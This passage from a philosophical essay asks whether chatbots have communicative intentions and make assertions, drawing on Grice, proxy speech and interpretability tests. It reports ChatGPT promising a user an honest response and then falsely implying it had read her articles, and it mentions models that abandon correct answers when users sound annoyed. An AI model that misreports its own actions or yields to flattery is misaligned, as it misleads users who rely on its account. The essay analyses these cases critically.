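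This would show that the system had settled on something and fitted other choices around it, as Bratman says people do. It would refute the claim that a system which produces text one piece at a time can't look beyond the next piece. It would also partly answer Stone and Stojnić's point about commitment.

But a plan to end a line with "light" is only a plan to use a word. Someone making up nonsense verse can choose her rhymes in advance without intending to tell anybody anything. Even if the model had also planned what the line would mean, the plan might not involve a listener. To have a communicative intention, the model must represent in some way what the user believes now and what she is meant to believe after reading the reply, and its choice of words must depend on both.

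Researchers could look for this too. Suppose a chatbot is about to tell a user that the river is rising, and researchers find a state in it that represents whether she already knows. If they change that state from "doesn't know" to "knows", a chatbot that was trying to inform her should skip the news and move on, perhaps to protecting her furniture. If it gave her the same news in the same words, it would not have been using her beliefs to plan what to say. Stone and Stojnić report that researchers still disagree about whether chatbots respond to other people's states of mind at all or only to shallow cues in the text, so the outcome is uncertain.

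Even if this succeeded, Grice's last condition would still have to be met, which is that the listener's recognition of the speaker's aim should help to convince her. Perhaps this condition is too strict. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves accept a simpler one, that a thought about bats leads the speaker to say "bat". By that standard, a state that represented the rising river and caused the sentence would be most of what we were looking for.

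The Jacobian lens finds contents that a network could put into words but hasn't. We might say that a person has something in mind in the same circumstances. Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an explicit belief as a thought that its owner could in principle put into words, so these contents are at least the right sort of thing to look for. But the lens gives only a list of words, and it would list some words for any vector. If "false" comes up while a model is discussing New York, the lens doesn't show what the model takes to be false, or whether it takes anything to be false. To show that such a content is part of an intention, researchers would have to change it and find that the reply changed to match.

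### Do chatbots assert anything?

Ezra Klein, a columnist at the *New York Times*, needed somewhere to send his children on two days when their usual camps were closed. GPT-5 gave him almost a dozen options, all real, and he enrolled one child in one of them. He relied on what it wrote as he might have relied on a well-informed friend. If a friend had said the camp was open and it turned out to be closed, Klein could have blamed the friend for telling him something false. It is less clear whether GPT-5, by producing the same words, would have told him anything.

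Cappelen and Dever say it would, because they think chatbots make assertions in the same way people do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say it wouldn't, because a sentence with no meaning can't assert anything. Stone and Stojnić hold that the sentence would be meaningful and could be false, but they insist that whether a system's words mean something and whether the system has asserted it are separate questions, and they answer only the first.

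Alternatively, somebody else may be making the assertion. A sign at a railway station may announce a delay that no employee has noticed, because a program writes the announcement from signalling data. Stone and Stojnić cite Nickel (2013) and Green and Michel (2022), who argue that such systems can speak as proxies for the people who design and run them. On this view, the railway has told its passengers that the train is late, and passengers who miss it because the sign was wrong can complain to the railway.

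Stone and Stojnić think that chatbots are different, because no designer has decided what a given reply should convey. This is a good reason not to look for the reply's *meaning* in a designer's intentions, but a weaker reason to deny that a company can speak through a chatbot. A minister's spokeswoman chooses her own words and may say things the minister has never considered, but he has authorised her to speak for him and has to answer for what she says. An airline seems to do something similar when it puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about refunds. A company that offers a general assistant, with a notice that its answers may be wrong, has authorised much less, and it would be strange to say that the company had told Klein about a summer camp.

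Whether the chatbot itself asserts anything depends on whether it can be answerable for what it says, which includes responding properly to objections. The conversation with Guinzburg shows how a system can seem to do this and fail. When she pointed out that it had quoted lines she hadn't written, ChatGPT agreed that she was right to be frustrated and promised "a full, honest response". It then explained that it had trouble opening some links but could usually read articles on Medium, which falsely implied that it had read the Medium articles she had sent.

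A speaker who answers for a claim withdraws it when there is good reason to and defends it when there isn't. A model that apologizes and then states a new falsehood on the same subject has retracted its claim in form only, and so has one that gives up a correct answer because the user sounds annoyed. By this standard, Slocum and colleagues' debates test answerability as well as belief, and a model that argues back with reasons does better than one that gives in. But those models were defending falsehoods, so firmness alone isn't enough. A better test would mix good objections with bad ones and see whether the system could tell them apart.

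A system that passed this test would be open to correction, but we might still be unable to hold it to its word. If a lock-keeper tells his neighbour that the river will stay below the bank, and it floods and ruins her carpets, she can go back to him the next day, and he will remember what he said. He may owe her an apology or some help with the carpets, and she will trust him less, which matters to him. If a chatbot told her the same thing, a new conversation would normally begin with no record of it. She could paste in the old reply, and the chatbot might well apologise, but it might also apologise for a reply she had made up.

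The company could retrain the model to give better advice about floods. That would be worth doing, but it is more like recalibrating a gauge than holding a speaker to what he said, because it changes what the system will say next time and does nothing about the earlier statement.

To hold a chatbot to its word, people would need at least a lasting record of what it had told them, which it could not disown and which affected how it dealt with them afterwards. Engineers could build such a record, but the chatbot would also need something to lose, such as a reputation that determined who consulted it or what work people allowed it to do. Companies have records and reputations, and we hold them to their word without first deciding whether they have minds. But a company also has directors who can feel ashamed of a broken promise and money to pay for new carpets. Until a chatbot has something comparable,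 the neighbour will have to take her complaint to whoever set it up to answer her.
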